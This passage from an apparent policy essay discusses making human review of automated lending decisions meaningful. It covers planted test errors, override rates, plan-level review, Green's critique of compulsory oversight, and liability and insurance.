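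Inspectors could also plant errors. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of harmless bags. Suppose a regulator slips 50 flawed applications into a lender's files over a year. Officers who read the applications might catch 60%, or about 30, while officers who merely sign them might catch 5%, or two or three. A pass mark of 20 would almost always separate the two groups. If the regulator tested every lender, it would catch nearly all nominal review, and a fine just above 5 would be enough to deter it, compared with the fine of 50 required before.

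*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software, recommends planted faults, among other measures. It also recommends comparing the time a competent reviewer needs with the time available. If there is too little time, the organisation should admit that the system acts alone and limit what it may do. The paper also recommends regular practice without the machine, which would help lenders keep staff who can judge a loan.

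*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also treats a reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors as not really reviewing. A lack of overrides is a useful warning sign, but a required override rate would be a bad target. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and officers must overturn 10% of its decisions, they will overturn at least eight correct ones in every 100 decisions.

People may also judge better when they face fewer, larger decisions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Users probably rejected some plans because of taste rather than concern about danger, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. A lender's officers might accomplish more by examining the system's lending policy every month than by signing each loan.

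The most serious problem Green raises is that organisations often adopt an algorithm because it outperforms the people they then ask to check it, and no form of review removes this problem. In those cases, compulsory review can add errors as well as cost. Green would require government agencies to justify the algorithm itself, publish evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. People would then make judgements when they have more time, though an agency could still treat the justification as a formality.

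### Liability and insurance

Courts can change the payoffs by making firms pay for the harm they cause. In the ten-firm model, each firm that delegates gains 5 and reduces its nine rivals' payoffs by 9 in total. It would lose by delegating if it had to pay more than five ninths of that harm in damages. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products covers software, but it lets people claim compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wrongly refused loan or a gradual loss of expertise across an industry.

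Compulsory insurance would help with start-ups that are too small to pay damages. An insurer must price the risk in advance and could charge less to a lender whose officers catch planted errors. If the insurer charged every lender the same premium, insurance would weaken deterrence, because a careless lender would pass its losses to the insurer.
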